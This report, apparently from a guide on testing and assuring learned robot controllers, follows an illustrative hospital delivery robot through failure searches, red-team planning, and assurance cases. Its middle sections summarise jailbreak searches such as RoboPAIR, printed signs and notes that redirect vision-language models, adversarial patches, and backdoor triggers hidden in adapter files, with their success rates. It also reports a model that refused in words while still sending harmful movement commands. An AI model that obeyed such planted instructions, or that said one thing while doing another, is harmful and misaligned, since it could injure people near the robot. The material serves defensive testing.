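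Training for provability also reduces accuracy. One of the classifiers recognised 83.5% of a set of tiny pictures, and the verifier could prove for 66.0% that changes of up to 2/255 would not alter the correct answer. For another classifier, trained to withstand changes of 8/255, these figures fell to 57.2% and 35.5%.

The illustrative robot's policy has 2.7 billion weights, about 20 times as many as VGG-16. Even a much faster verifier would need a precise rule to check, and nobody can describe "all images that contain a patient" as ranges of pixel values. Proofs that cover changes of 1/255 in pixel values or movements of a hundredth of a millimetre don't cover a patient who sits in a wheelchair instead of standing, or a camera that a linen trolley has knocked a few degrees.

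Some contest problems avoid this by placing an image generator in front of an aircraft's taxiing controller. Four numbers then determine the whole image: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two values that vary the surroundings. A verifier can check ranges of these numbers, but the proof covers only images the generator can produce, so it doesn't apply to wet runways if the generator never draws them.

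Cofer concluded in 2023 that networks with a few well-defined numerical inputs could be used even in the most critical aircraft functions, but that complex ones could not yet meet the assurance objectives. The makers of the illustrative robot could make the same distinction. If a small network predicts the braking distance from speed, load and slope, they could prove that it never predicts a shorter distance for a heavier load. But they need to search for failures in the policy that interprets camera images.

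Verifiers can have bugs too. Ladner and colleagues include problems with known answers, and others with hidden counterexamples, to catch tools that wrongly report a proof. Rounding can also cause errors, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic while a robot's processor rounds every result. The makers should therefore prove a slightly stricter rule than the one they need.

### How a failure search works

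A failure search needs four things: a simulator that runs the complete robot, a set of adjustable conditions, a measure of safety, and an optimiser that chooses what to try next. For the illustrative robot, the conditions θ could include the moment a patient steps out, the patient's speed, the lighting, the load and the grip of the floor. A suitable measure is

ρ(θ) = min_t (g_t − 0.5),

where g_t is the gap in metres to the nearest person at time t, counting only the times when the robot is moving. If ρ is negative, the robot has broken its half-metre rule.

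The optimiser searches for conditions that make ρ as small as possible. Because ρ is smaller for a run in which the gap fell to 0.6 metres than for one in which it never fell below 2 metres, the optimiser can try more conditions like those of the first run. A pass or fail result would give it little guidance, because most runs pass. The makers also need to measure whether the robot finished its delivery, because a robot that never moved would pass every test of the gap.

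As in training, they should run the tests both with the command checker's filter on and with it off.

### Shadows and crossings on Boeing's runway

Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, applied this method to TaxiNet, Boeing's network for following a runway's centre line. They used VerifAI, a toolkit for testing systems with learned parts, with the X-Plane flight simulator. Boeing didn't tell the Berkeley researchers on the team which images it had trained the network on, so they didn't know in advance where the gaps were.

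The tests varied the aircraft's position and heading, the clouds, the rain and the time of day. The aircraft started up to 8 metres from the centre line. It had to come within 1.5 metres of the line in the first 10 seconds and stay there for the rest of a 30-second run. Failures were so common that random sampling was enough to find them. In more than 4,000 runs, the aircraft met this requirement 55% of the time and left the runway entirely in 9.1%.

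The researchers plotted ρ against each condition and found several separate problems. The network did badly in the early morning, when the light was dim. It also veered off the runway about 1,450 metres along, where another runway crosses and interrupts the painted lines.

The third problem was harder to explain. The aircraft's performance fluctuated on clear afternoons, although the runway was bright. The researchers noticed that the aircraft's shadow was moving across the camera's view. When they switched off shadows in the simulator, the fluctuations disappeared. They then replaced the network's estimates with the true position and heading, and the aircraft passed every case it had failed before. This showed that the fault lay in the network, not the steering program.

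They retrained the network several times, always with as many images as Boeing had used:

| Training images | Runs that met the rule | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's original set | 55% | 9.1% |
| New set with varied weather, times and positions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Similar set, with the conditions spread more evenly | 83% | 0.6% |
| New set with extra images of the crossing and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

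Most of the improvement came from general variety in the training images. The extra images of the crossing helped there, but the aircraft still strayed several metres from the line, and the version trained on them did worse on the rest of the runway than the other retrained versions.

Adding only failures to the existing data worked less well. Fremont and colleagues further trained the version that had reached 82%, using 20% more images. With ordinary varied images it reached 85%. With images from conditions that an automated search had identified as likely to cause failure, it stayed at 82%, and with images of the crossing alone it fell to 73%. Makers whose robot fails at glass doors should therefore not retrain it mainly on glass doors. Even the best version failed in 14% of runs, which the researchers call clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system, though TaxiNet was only a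 prototype.

### A knife in the robot's path

*RedVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026) is a two-stage method for searching for physical harm caused by vision-language-action models. It leaves the instruction unchanged and adds one hazardous or fragile object to an ordinary scene.

In the first stage, they choose where to put the object:

1. They run the task undisturbed and record the path of the gripper. From this they mark where the arm travels, where it grasps things and where it moves back and forth.
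2. They choose a type of harm, such as knocking something over or picking up a dangerous item, and place a suitable object in one of the marked regions.
3. They use a stand-in model to check that the harm can occur, and confirm that the robot could still complete the task without causing it.

In the second stage, they run the model under test. If it causes no harm, they find the point x* where the gripper came closest to the object, or where it closed nearest to the object if the intended harm involves grasping. They then move the object from its position p_k towards that point:

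p_{k+1} = p_k + α (x* − p_k) / ‖x* − p_k‖.

With a step α of 1 centimetre, ten iterations move the object at most 10 centimetres. If the new position would make objects overlap or the scene collapse, the program halves the step. The search stops as soon as the harm occurs. It uses only the robot's movements, so it doesn't need access to the model's weights.

Zhang and colleagues tested six models in simulation, on ten groups of scenarios that covered damage to property, the robot and its surroundings, and the misuse of dangerous items. The average attack success rate ranged from 64.9% for OpenVLA to 95.5% for π0.5. When the harm required one event to follow another, the search succeeded in fewer than 30% of trials with OpenVLA, but in 70% to 98% of trials with the other models.

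OpenVLA's lower attack success rate may reflect weaker task performance rather than greater safety, because a model that often fails to reach its target has fewer chances to hit something on the way. OpenVLA completed 76.5% of the ordinary tasks, while its improved version, OpenVLA-OFT, completed 97.1% and had an attack success rate of 90.5%. Most of the harm occurred while the robots were completing or attempting their tasks, so the search mainly found unsafe ways of carrying out the tasks.

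The headline rates should be read with care because the search gives each model several chances to fail. When Zhang and colleagues replayed the scenes found for π0.5 on the same model, a single attempt caused harm 59.3% of the time, and at least one of five attempts did so 87.7% of the time. Repetition also mattered before any object was moved from its initial placement, when at least one of five attempts caused harm in 49.0% to 82.6% of cases, depending on the model. Much of the method's success therefore comes from choosing a good starting position. A robot that passes a scene once may fail it on the next attempt, so its makers should repeat each run.

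The researchers also ran π0 and π0.5 on real Franka arms, which completed the three ordinary tasks more than 90% of the time. When the researchers put a knife on the target object or cups in the arm's path, the arms grasped the knife or knocked over the cups in more than 80% of trials, with ten trials per task. The test was small, but it shows that the problem also occurs outside the simulator.

### A guard trained on the failures

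Zhang and colleagues used their recordings to train SimpleVLA-Guard, a small network that stops the arm when it predicts harm. It scores the risk at each moment of a task from π0's internal signals. Its training data included harmful runs, safe runs with a hazardous object present, and ordinary runs.

| | Tasks in the guard's training data | Two new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success without the guard | 90.9% | 98.3% |
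| Attack success with the guard | 31.4% | 46.7% |
| Reduction in percentage points | 59.5 | 51.6 |
| Relative reduction | 65% | 52% |
| Loss of success on ordinary tasks, in points | 4.1 | 10.0 |

The published reduction of "up to 59.5%" is therefore in percentage points. The guard is useful, but almost half of the attacks on new tasks still succeeded, and it reduced ordinary performance more on those tasks. It also relies on signals from the policy it supervises, so if an attacker changes the policy's weights, the guard's readings may no longer mean what they did in training. Like the monitor for unfamiliar inputs, such a guard is better used as an early warning than as a replacement for the illustrative robot's laser-based filter.

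### Searching for different kinds of failure

An optimiser that finds one weakness may keep producing slight variations of it. The makers learn little more from a hundred failures at the same glass door than from one. Two methods from 2026 therefore reward variety as well as failure.

Kanwal, Valle and colleagues (2026), in *FATE-VLA*, published in June, asked simulated arms to pick up one of seven objects. Their program trains a simple classifier on the scenes it has tried so far and uses it to predict which new scenes will fail. In one version, each candidate scene gets the score

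w · p_fail + (1 − w) · D,

where p_fail is the predicted probability of failure and D is the scaled distance to the nearest scene already tried. The weight w starts near zero and rises to 0.85, so the search explores widely at first and then concentrates on likely failures.

Across 200 scenes, the model GR00T N1.6 failed in 35.6% of random scenes and in 65.3% of those chosen with the best version of the method. Choosing scenes only for their variety gave 36.5%, barely more than random selection, so the improvement came from the classifier. The failures found with the best version were also slightly more spread out. OpenVLA failed in 95.3% of random scenes, so the method had little room to improve on random selection.

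*Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) describes Q-DEG, which changes 25 numbers, including the positions of objects, the camera and the light, and corrects any scene that no longer matches the instruction. For instance, if the task is to pick up the bowl next to the plate, the bowl has to stay near the plate.

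Q-DEG measures variety by the model's internal signals at the start of each run, which it reduces to two numbers that place the scene on a 100-by-100 grid. A scene scores well if the model often fails in it, or if the scene lands in a cell where the search has found few failures. The method runs each scene four times and ignores those in which the model fails every time, because it needs successful runs for retraining.

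Zhao and colleagues then trained each model on its own successes in these difficult scenes, together with a tenth of its original data. They compared this with training on successes from random scenes and from a search that only maximised failures. For π0.5, the success rates were:

| Test scenes | Original model | Trained with random scenes | Trained with a failure-only search | Trained with Q-DEG |
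|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard tasks | 98.4% | 85.6% | 93.6% | 95.6% |
| New scenes from random sampling | 77.4% | 78.0% | 83.3% | 88.1% |
| New scenes from the failure-only search | 55.0% | 49.4% | 69.2% | 58.0% |
| New scenes from Q-DEG | 38.0% | 61.8% | 70.5% | 81.8% |

The largest gain, 43.8 percentage points, was on scenes that Q-DEG generated. Q-DEG beat the failure-only search by an average of less than two points across the four rows, but its advantage was larger for OpenVLA-OFT, at 79.2% against 64.8%. Every retrained model lost some ability on the standard tasks.

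A maker who wants to know where a robot is dangerous should adapt both methods before using them, because they count unfinished tasks, whereas RedVLA counts harm. They would count it as a failure if a robot stopped safely in front of a patient, but not if it hit the patient and then delivered the medicine. Q-DEG also ignores scenes where the robot always fails, which makes sense for training but could hide the worst hazards from someone deciding whether to release the robot.

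### Why a search does not measure how often a robot fails

Kanwal and colleagues report that GR00T's success rate dropped from 64.4% to 34.7% when only the choice of scenes changed. If a search tends to select difficult scenes, the robot will fail more often in testing than in ordinary use.

Reweighting can correct for this if the makers know how often each condition occurs in service. Let p(x) be the probability of condition x in the hospital and q(x) the probability with which the testers chose it. They can estimate the failure rate from N runs as

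(1/N) Σ_i F_i · p(x_i) / q(x_i),

where F_i is 1 if run i failed and 0 otherwise. Statisticians call this importance sampling.

Suppose 1% of the illustrative robot's encounters involve a wheelchair in dim light. The makers devote 500 of 1,000 simulated encounters to this condition and see 25 failures. The other 500 runs are ordinary, and one of them fails. The raw failure rate is 2.6%, but the corrected estimate is

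0.01 × 25/500 + 0.99 × 1/500 ≈ 0.25%.

The one ordinary failure accounts for most of that figure. Without it, the estimate would be 0.05%, so the makers would need many more ordinary runs before relying on either number. The number of failure-free runs needed depends on the claim and should be settled as part of the release decision.

The correction also fails if the testers never try a condition that matters, or if nobody knows how common that condition is. The makers can count wheelchairs and measure the light in a corridor, but they probably cannot say how often a knife will lie exactly where RedVLA put it. Conditions that an attacker chooses have no natural frequency at all.

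### When tests are too aggressive

A robot that passes a harsh test may still fail a mild one when testers judge harshness by speed, force or the number of failures, as Weng, Castillo and colleagues (2022) point out in *On the Comparability and Optimal Aggressiveness of the Adversarial Scenario-based Safety Testing*. For example, the illustrative robot might recognise a person running towards it at 3 metres per second, because nothing else in the corridor moves that fast, but mistake a patient shuffling along at 0.2 metres per second for furniture. Weng and colleagues instead propose comparing tests by the set of starting states from which the robot almost always stays safe.

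They also prove that no order of trying the same test conditions is best for every robot. If testers know nothing about a robot, so that every possible behaviour is equally likely, all orders find failures equally fast on average. Real robots, however, usually behave similarly in similar scenes, and FATE-VLA's classifier depends on this. The theorem is still a reason not to assume that the scenes hardest for last year's policy will be hardest for this year's.

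Some tests are so harsh that no policy could pass them. If the illustrative robot is at top speed when a simulated patient steps out one metre ahead, braking can't prevent contact. Unless a search excludes such cases, it will find plenty of them, and they won't help the makers tell a good policy from a bad one.

Zhao and colleagues saw a similar effect when they sampled their 25 conditions evenly across the full permitted range. One of their models, π0-FAST, failed so consistently that in 3,200 runs they found no scene where it sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed, so they had nothing to train on.

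Discarding every scene in which even the backup controller fails would excuse a policy that made a collision unavoidable by driving too fast past a hidden doorway. The makers should therefore start each simulated run several metres before the doorway, so that the policy chooses its own speed. If a patient then steps out too close for the robot to stop, the robot has broken the requirement that it can always stop short of places where someone may be out of sight.

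### From the simulator to the corridor

A simulator can produce false alarms, such as a robot that slips because the simulated floor is too smooth. It can also miss real failures. Fremont and colleagues noticed that X-Plane seemed to draw rain only when its intensity was above about 25%, so they couldn't test light rain. A glass door might look harmless in a simulator that lacks realistic reflections but confuse the robot's camera in a real hospital.

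The makers can measure this gap between simulation and reality by repeating a sample of simulated runs with the real robot and a dummy. The sample should include passes as well as failures, because repeating only the failures would reveal false alarms but not the dangers that the simulator misses. The makers should also compare how far from the dummy the robot stops in simulation and in reality. If it stops 0.9 metres away in simulation and 0.6 metres away in the corridor, it passes both times, but the simulator overestimates the distance by 30 centimetres.

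Retraining can also teach a policy the test scenes without making it safer elsewhere. Zhao and colleagues tested their retrained models on a real robot arm that had to find a bowl on a table. The original model and those trained with the simpler searches often moved to the same wrong spots, apparently because they had memorised positions from training. The model trained with Q-DEG reached the bowl more consistently, though each task had only 20 trials.

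In simulation, they kept a fifth of each method's difficult scenes out of training. This is sensible, but scenes from the same search can be very similar, so the makers of the illustrative robot should also set aside some ordinary deliveries and some failures that a different search method found, and keep both out of every round of retraining. Old failures are still useful for checking that a known fault hasn't returned. To find out whether the new policy is safer in general, the makers need to run a fresh search against it, with at least as many attempts as they used on the old one.

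## Attacking the whole robot before release

A failure search tries conditions that the makers thought to list, such as dim light or a slippery floor. A red team can also give the robot orders, hang up a notice, unplug a sensor, log in with a borrowed password, or combine these. Because the team attacks the whole robot, it also tests whether the filter, the isolation and the signed messages work together as the makers assumed.

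### Planning the exercise

The makers of the example hospital robot should settle the terms of the attack test in writing before it starts. The test should cover the robot as the hospital will receive it, including the dispatch server and the makers' support accounts. Every exclusion leaves a gap in the evidence, so they should record why they excluded that part and who will test it instead.

The red team's access to the robot can match that of the attackers in the threat model, who range from a visitor to an intruder at the manufacturer. The team should still get the design documents and source code, because a real attacker can spend a year learning how the robot works and the team may have only two weeks. For each attack that succeeds, the team then works out the least access an attacker would have needed.

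A fixed duration limits what the makers can claim afterwards. They can usefully say that "three people with the source code spent 40 hours trying to alter the map and failed", but not that "the map is secure". If the team uses AI tools to look for flaws, it should record which ones and how long they ran.

For physical safety, Liu and colleagues recommend safety cages, low speed and force, soft targets and an independent emergency stop. The stop must be independent because the red team may take over the software that reads the ordinary one. Low speed makes a test safer but less informative. At 0.3 metres per second, the illustrative robot stops within about 10 centimetres, compared with 1.43 metres at top speed. The team can therefore start slowly, then repeat successful attacks and near misses at full speed in a closed corridor with a padded dummy.

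The criteria for a successful attack should come from the robot's requirements. For example, an attack succeeds if it makes the robot move while the dummy is within half a metre, but not if it only makes the robot give a strange answer. The budget should also include time for a second round of attacks, because a fix may block only the exact attack that the team demonstrated.

### How the HACMS attackers worked with the builders

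Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017) is the red team's account of the HACMS programme. The security company Assured Information Security did most of the attacking, while Draper and Oxford University developed tools that check software mathematically.

The attackers first assessed each unmodified vehicle and gave the builders a list of its flaws. The programme ruled some of these out of scope, and the builders used the rest to guide their rebuilding. At the end of each phase, the attackers tested the new version and handed over their findings for the next phase. When the programme chose a new vehicle for the third phase, the attackers did another initial assessment.

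The testers started by reading the manuals and watching the system in normal use. They then sketched how they would have designed it and asked where the real designers might have run short of time or accepted a compromise. After that, they took the hardware and software apart, monitored the data passing between components, and wrote a test for each suspected weakness. The results of one test suggested others, so they kept repeating the cycle.

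Draper credits the final vehicles with "an unprecedented level of security against many important classes of attack". This fits the red team's failure to take control of the rebuilt quadcopter, but flaws remained:

- One aircraft could leave its permitted area, and a ground vehicle could crash into obstacles because its software had a poor model of how fast it slowed down. The specifications did not match what the builders wanted.
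- Communications weaknesses survived because the programme had decided early on that many aspects of communications security were out of scope.
- Some users of the proof tools who were not experts could believe they had stronger guarantees than the tools provided.

The ground vehicle's flaw is the most relevant one for the hospital robot. If the robot's filter assumes the wrong braking strength, a proof of the filter's code will not reveal the error, but a tester can reveal it by pouring water on the floor. Draper Laboratory also showed that its model checker could find a replay attack that people had already found by hand. Developers can rerun a check like that after every software change.

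### Hostile instructions

Learned control, which the HACMS vehicles lacked, gives attackers more ways to attack a robot, and some require no software flaw. One of these is a jailbreak, an instruction worded to make a language model do something it was trained to refuse.

*Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2024) describes RoboPAIR, a program that automates the search for such instructions. One language model generates an instruction, and the robot's model responds. Two other models score the response, one for how harmful it is and the other for whether the robot could carry it out. RoboPAIR uses the scores to improve the next instruction, for up to ten rounds. The researchers tried seven harmful tasks five times on each of three systems.

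| System | Attacker's access | Plain harmful requests | RoboPAIR | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins, a driving model | Full | 5 of 35 | 35 of 35 | A dangerous driving plan |
| Jackal, a wheeled robot with GPT-4o | Partial | 1 of 35 | 35 of 35 | The robot carried out actions towards the harmful task |
| Go2, a robot dog with GPT-3.5 | Spoken commands only | 3 of 35 | 35 of 35 | The requested action physically happened |

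The identical scores represent very different results. Dolphins never drove a car. The Go2 moved, but the bomb-delivery task only required it to walk a metre and sit down, which is harmless without a bomb. Robey and colleagues also conclude that whether a robot's action is harmful depends on the situation.

Two simpler methods that involved no search succeeded on the Go2 in 34 of 35 and 31 of 35 attempts, so an attacker doesn't need a special program. The researchers also developed RoboPAIR's instructions on a separate copy of the language model before speaking them to the robot, so limiting the number of attempts on the robot would not have stopped them. Some commands switched off the Go2's obstacle avoidance. The illustrative robot's policy has no permission to change the command checker, and the red team should confirm that no spoken or typed order can change it either.

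In *BadRobot*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested robot arms controlled by GPT-4-turbo. The arms carried out about 23% of plainly worded harmful requests and 69% on average when the researchers used their attacks, with 35 attempts per attack. In some replies, the model apologised and refused in words but still included the movement command, which the control software acts on regardless of the apology.

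### Misleading signs

A visitor who cannot give the robot orders can still put text where its camera will see it. In *CHAI* (2025), another vehicle blocked a small robotic vehicle, and a vision-language model had to decide whether to stop. GPT-4o wrongly chose to drive on in 4% of the photographs without a sign. This rose to 88% with a printed sign on the vehicle ahead and 93% with a sign beside the route. For InternVL, a smaller open model, the rate rose from 17% to 54% with the sign on the vehicle and 42% with the sign beside the route. GPT-4o sometimes mentioned the risk of a collision but still followed the sign.

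These percentages count decisions about photographs, not collisions. The same researchers ran a closed-loop test, in which each movement changes the camera's next image. A simulated drone always landed on a clear roof until they added a sign, after which it landed on a cluttered one in 92% of runs.

In a larger study from August 2026, *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues gave three models photographs of a table with fruit, baskets and one of 20 printed notes, and asked them to plan a sorting task. No robot arm moved in any of the 5,670 trials. The notes redirected GPT-4o in 27.0% of attack trials, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 29.4% and Qwen3-VL-32B in 5.0%. A friendly note with no instruction never redirected a model, so the content of the notes caused the failures.

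Notes that claimed the authority of an operator or safety system had the highest success rates, 57% to 80% on GPT-4o and Gemini, while notes that looked like ordinary labels never worked. More detailed commands are not necessarily safer. Stating the sorting rule in the operator's command made both models easier to mislead, apparently because the note could then replace that rule.

Samarakoon and colleagues say that Qwen's rate was low because it overlooked the notes, and that it complied whenever it mentioned one. The second claim is inconsistent with their own counts, in which Qwen mentioned and rejected the note in 20.2% of the failed attacks, or about 345 trials, compared with 90 successful attacks. Newer models have since replaced all three, so a maker has to test the exact model in its robot.

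### Altered images and false sensor signals

An attacker can also use a printed pattern that means nothing to a person but changes the policy's movements. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) describes such patterns for OpenVLA. With full access to the model, the attack succeeded in every simulated set of tasks. Without that access, its success rate was 86.0% for simulated patterns and 79.3% for physical ones.

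In comparison runs, OpenVLA failed 23.5% of the time with no pattern in view and 39.5% with an ordinary one. Almost any attack would look successful on an arm that already fails this often. About 40 percentage points of the 79.3% come from the attack's design. In a demonstration, a real Franka arm stopped working when the attack pattern came into view, resumed when someone removed it, and stopped again when it returned.

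An adversarial object can make a robot fail more often even when only one of its cameras sees it. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports tests of such an object on two models, RDT and π0. Task success fell by 14% to 19% when one camera could see the object and by 31% to 40% when three could. Wrist cameras were more vulnerable than the overhead camera. The researchers also tried the attack on a physical Aloha robot.

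False sensor signals are a separate problem because the reading itself is wrong. Light can cause false readings in a camera or laser scanner, and sound can do the same in a microphone. Liu and colleagues point out that such errors can grow, since a wrong movement changes the next view, which can cause another wrong movement. But a physical attack has to keep working as the distance, angle and lighting change.

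Testers of the example robot can feed false readings into its software through a test connection, so they don't have to shine lasers around a hospital. This shows how the robot responds to a bad reading, but they also need a separate bench test of the sensor to find out whether an outsider could produce that reading.

### The robot that struck a toy hand

*Nightmare Humanoid Robot Scenario* (Koetsier, 2026) reported in October that researchers at the IROS robotics conference had shown a hacked robot attacking a model hand with a knife. The report was based on *MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025), which used a single UR5e arm on a wheeled Segway base, not a humanoid. Both the knife and the hand were toys.

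Researchers planted hidden triggers in a small add-on file of numbers that adapts a shared language model to one robot's job. They left the shared model unchanged, so checking only that model would miss the attack. A maker has to have the red team test such files too.

Koetsier also describes a near-100% success rate across robot models. The published rates, from 97.3% to 100%, are for seven language models and measure whether the written plans contained the harmful steps. When Al Nahian and colleagues counted how often simulated robots completed their plans, they used only ordinary tasks without a trigger. They don't report how many attempts they made with the real arm, so their demonstration shows that a robot can carry out such a plan but not how often it would.

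### Measuring what the robot does

A model's words are a poor measure in both directions. It may refuse and still send the command, as in *BadRobot*. It may also agree to something the robot can't do, because the object is out of reach or a collision filter intervenes. Liu and colleagues recommend that testers report two rates for N attacks:

P = (plans that meet the attacker's goal) / N

E = (runs that end in the state the attacker wanted) / N

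Suppose a red team tries 200 times to make each of two versions of the illustrative robot drive into a dummy. Version A plans to do so 90 times (P = 45%) and hits the dummy twice (E = 1%). Version B plans to do so 20 times (P = 10%) and hits the dummy 10 times (E = 5%). Version B would look safer in a test of the language model alone, even though it hits the dummy five times as often.

Testers also need measurements from the whole run, not just the final state, because a robot can brush past a patient and still end up at the right ward. They should take these measurements with their own cameras, since an attack that falsifies the robot's sensor readings also falsifies its logs.

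| Measure | What to record on the delivery robot |
|---|---|
| Physical outcome | Smallest gap to the dummy while the robot is moving, speed at any contact, wrong deliveries, blocked doorways |
| Time to detection | Seconds from the first false input to the first alarm or reduction in speed |
| Backup response | Whether the filter or backup controller acted, and where the robot stopped |
| False alarms | Needless stops per 100 ordinary deliveries |
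| Task success with defences on | Share of ordinary deliveries completed on time |

Detection is useful only if it leaves the robot enough room to stop.

### Testing the defences

Evaluating a defence requires all of these measurements, not only the attack success rate. Samarakoon and colleagues tested three defences against their notes, and the table shows the attack success rates that remained.

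| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Telling the model to ignore text in the scene | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Asking the model in a separate request to check the plan | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Covering all text in the image | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

None of the defences reduced success at sorting, but sorting fruit doesn't require reading. A hospital robot with all text covered couldn't read a ward name or a medicine label. The researchers also reused the same notes without adapting them to get past the defences, so the zeros apply to an attacker who doesn't know the defences are there.

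The defences in *BadRobot* did worse. A check that compares the model's words with its actions cut the success rates of the three attacks on one model from 40%, 36% and 60% to 34%, 21% and 58%. Zhang and colleagues report an average reduction of 22%, but this is a relative figure that includes plain requests, and the average in percentage points is 7.5. Their other defence, extra training on simulated experience, weakened one attack and slightly strengthened the other two.

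*CertVLA* (2026) offers a better model for such tests. It mainly measures how often the robot completes its task under attack with the defence on, over whole simulated runs with four policies, including π0.5. Its guarantee applies only if the attacker's changes stay within a limited part of the image. The researchers also ran ten trials per task on a real two-armed robot. Even ten successes in ten trials would be compatible with a true success rate of only 74%.

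The illustrative robot's red team should attack each defence twice, first without knowing about it and then knowing its full design. If the attackers do much better the second time, the defence depends on secrecy, which will last only until someone buys a robot and takes it apart. The team should also record what each defence shares with the policy, because Liu and colleagues warn that a supervising model may fail in the same way as the planner if it comes from the same model family or uses the same false state estimate.

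### Errors that distort the results

Testing a model without its robot takes few resources and helps in choosing between models. But it leaves out the filter, the delays and the floor, so it can't show whether the robot is safe to release.

Testing each attack once misses many attacks that work only sometimes. An attack with a 20% chance of success will probably fail a single test, but ten attempts give an 89% chance of seeing it succeed at least once. For the same reason, one failed attack after a repair is weak evidence that the repair works.

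Reporting only successful attacks causes two problems. If a team tries 200 signs and publishes only the best one, readers can't tell how hard it was to find. That sign may also work only in the scene it was developed for. In *CHAI*, signs designed for individual images of a landing site fooled GPT-4o 84% of the time on those images, but only 48% of the time on new ones. A sign designed to work across many images did almost equally well on both, at 73% and 71%. Testers should therefore measure final success rates on scenes they didn't use to develop the attacks. They should also list the attacks that failed, so that the next team doesn't repeat them.

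### A two-week plan for the delivery robot

This plan assumes three testers and a safety officer who holds the independent emergency stop and takes no part in the attacks. They work in a closed corridor with padded dummies and empty medicine boxes. Each attack has a harmless counterpart, such as a sign with no instruction on it.

| Day | Work | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Test the emergency stop, fix the software version and run 60 ordinary deliveries | Normal success rate and number of needless stops |
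| 2 | Study the design with the makers and rank possible attacks by the injury they could cause | A list of attacks with success criteria |
| 3 | Try hostile orders in simulation, then the ten most promising on the robot, ten times each | Rates for plans and for physical outcomes |
| 4 | Place signs, patterns and objects along the route, in varied light | Smallest gaps, and wrong deliveries |
| 5 | Feed in false camera, laser and wheel readings, first with the wheels off the floor | Time to detection, and whether the backup acted |
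| 6 | Forge and delay messages on an isolated network, offer altered updates and misuse a support account | Refused and accepted commands, files and data requests |
| 7 | Give the testers control of the policy's computer and full details of every defence | Whether the checker still keeps the robot away from the dummy |
| 8 | Makers repair what they can while the testers prepare variations of the successful attacks | A new software version with a list of changes |
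| 9 | Repeat each successful attack ten times, then try the variations | Success rates before and after the repairs |
| 10 | Repeat the 60 ordinary deliveries and write up all attempts, including the failures | Cost of the repairs to normal work |

Day 7 matters most because it covers hidden triggers and attacks nobody has thought of yet. If the robot stays away from the dummy even when an attacker chooses every movement the policy proposes, how the attacker got in matters less.

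One day is enough to correct a permission or a speed limit but not to retrain a policy. If a flaw requires retraining, the makers should schedule another round of attacks on the new version. They should also remember that two weeks is a short test, since the HACMS attackers had six weeks for a quadcopter without any learned control.

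## Assembling the evidence and deciding on release and updates

The makers of the example hospital robot now have kernel proofs, braking measurements, failure searches and a red team's report. To decide whether the robot may enter a ward, they must connect this material to a stated level of safety in an assurance case, which has four elements. A claim is a statement that could be false. Evidence is a record that other people can inspect, such as a test log. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, and the assumptions are conditions that this reasoning relies on without proof.

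### A short case for the delivery robot

In this illustrative case, the makers want to start a three-month trial of version 2.3 in one hospital, with a staff member walking beside the robot. Their top claim is that the robot will move within half a metre of a person in fewer than one in 1,000 encounters, provided nobody interferes with its sensors. The operating domain is level vinyl corridors, including freshly mopped ones, with loads of up to 40 kilograms and people who walk at up to 1.2 metres per second. A separate case covers people who step out of doorways. The evidence in one row of the table is too weak to support the top claim.

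| Supporting claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Every movement command passes through the command checker. | Kernel proofs for this processor and configuration; a red team that controlled the policy's computer found no way around the checker. | The seal on the casing is intact, which staff check daily. |
| 2. The checker detects any person ahead from 4 metres away. | 6,000 approaches by standing, seated and lying dummies, on wet and dry floors, without a miss | The laser's window is clean, which the robot tests continuously. |
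| 3. The robot stops within 1.43 metres of a stop command. | 6,000 stops from top speed with a full load on dry vinyl, all within 1.43 metres | Technicians inspect the brakes every month. |
| 4. The robot runs only approved software. | It refused all 400 altered, outdated and unsigned updates that testers offered. | Nobody has stolen both signing keys. |

Rows 2 and 3 depend on each other. If the checker detects an approaching patient 4 metres away and the brakes work as claimed, the robot stops just over half a metre from the patient.

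According to *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026), an argument is valid under UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, if evidence supports every claim and is itself factual and objective. Every row above has factual evidence, but the third row's evidence doesn't support its claim across the whole operating domain. The domain includes freshly mopped corridors, and all the braking tests took place on dry vinyl.

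If a wet floor halves the braking, the robot needs 2.55 metres to stop and will reach the patient. Another 6,000 laser tests would not help. The makers could limit the robot to about 0.9 metres per second on wet floors, but they would then need evidence that the robot recognises wet floors. They could also keep it away from mopped corridors, but that would require evidence that cleaners always report their work.

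### The York method for learned components

This case hardly depends on the learned policy, because the checker can overrule it. A learned component with its own safety task, such as a network that detects people the laser misses, needs a separate argument. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes a method for building such an argument, developed at the University of York. Engineers follow its six stages alongside development, and at the end of each stage they write part of the argument from a template.

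1. **Scope.** Engineers decide which of the machine's safety requirements the learned component has to meet.
2. **Requirements.** They restate these in measurable terms. For instance, "identify pedestrians in their correct position" becomes a rule that the box drawn around a pedestrian may be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that fits.
3. **Data.** They justify why the training data are relevant, accurate, balanced and complete enough.
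4. **Learning.** They keep a log of why they chose this model and its settings.
5. **Verification.** Other people test the model on data that the developers have never seen. If a network that predicts stopping distances is unsafe at three of the tested points, the testers gather more data around those points.
6. **Deployment.** Engineers install the model, monitor the assumptions behind it and log its errors. They repeat this stage for every update.

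The method covers only the learned component and assumes the machine's safety requirements are correct, so it wouldn't reveal that half a metre is too little for a patient with a drip stand. It was also written mainly for models that learn from a fixed set of labelled examples. A maker who starts from a published vision-language-action model may not be able to complete the third and fourth stages, because someone else chose the data and settings.

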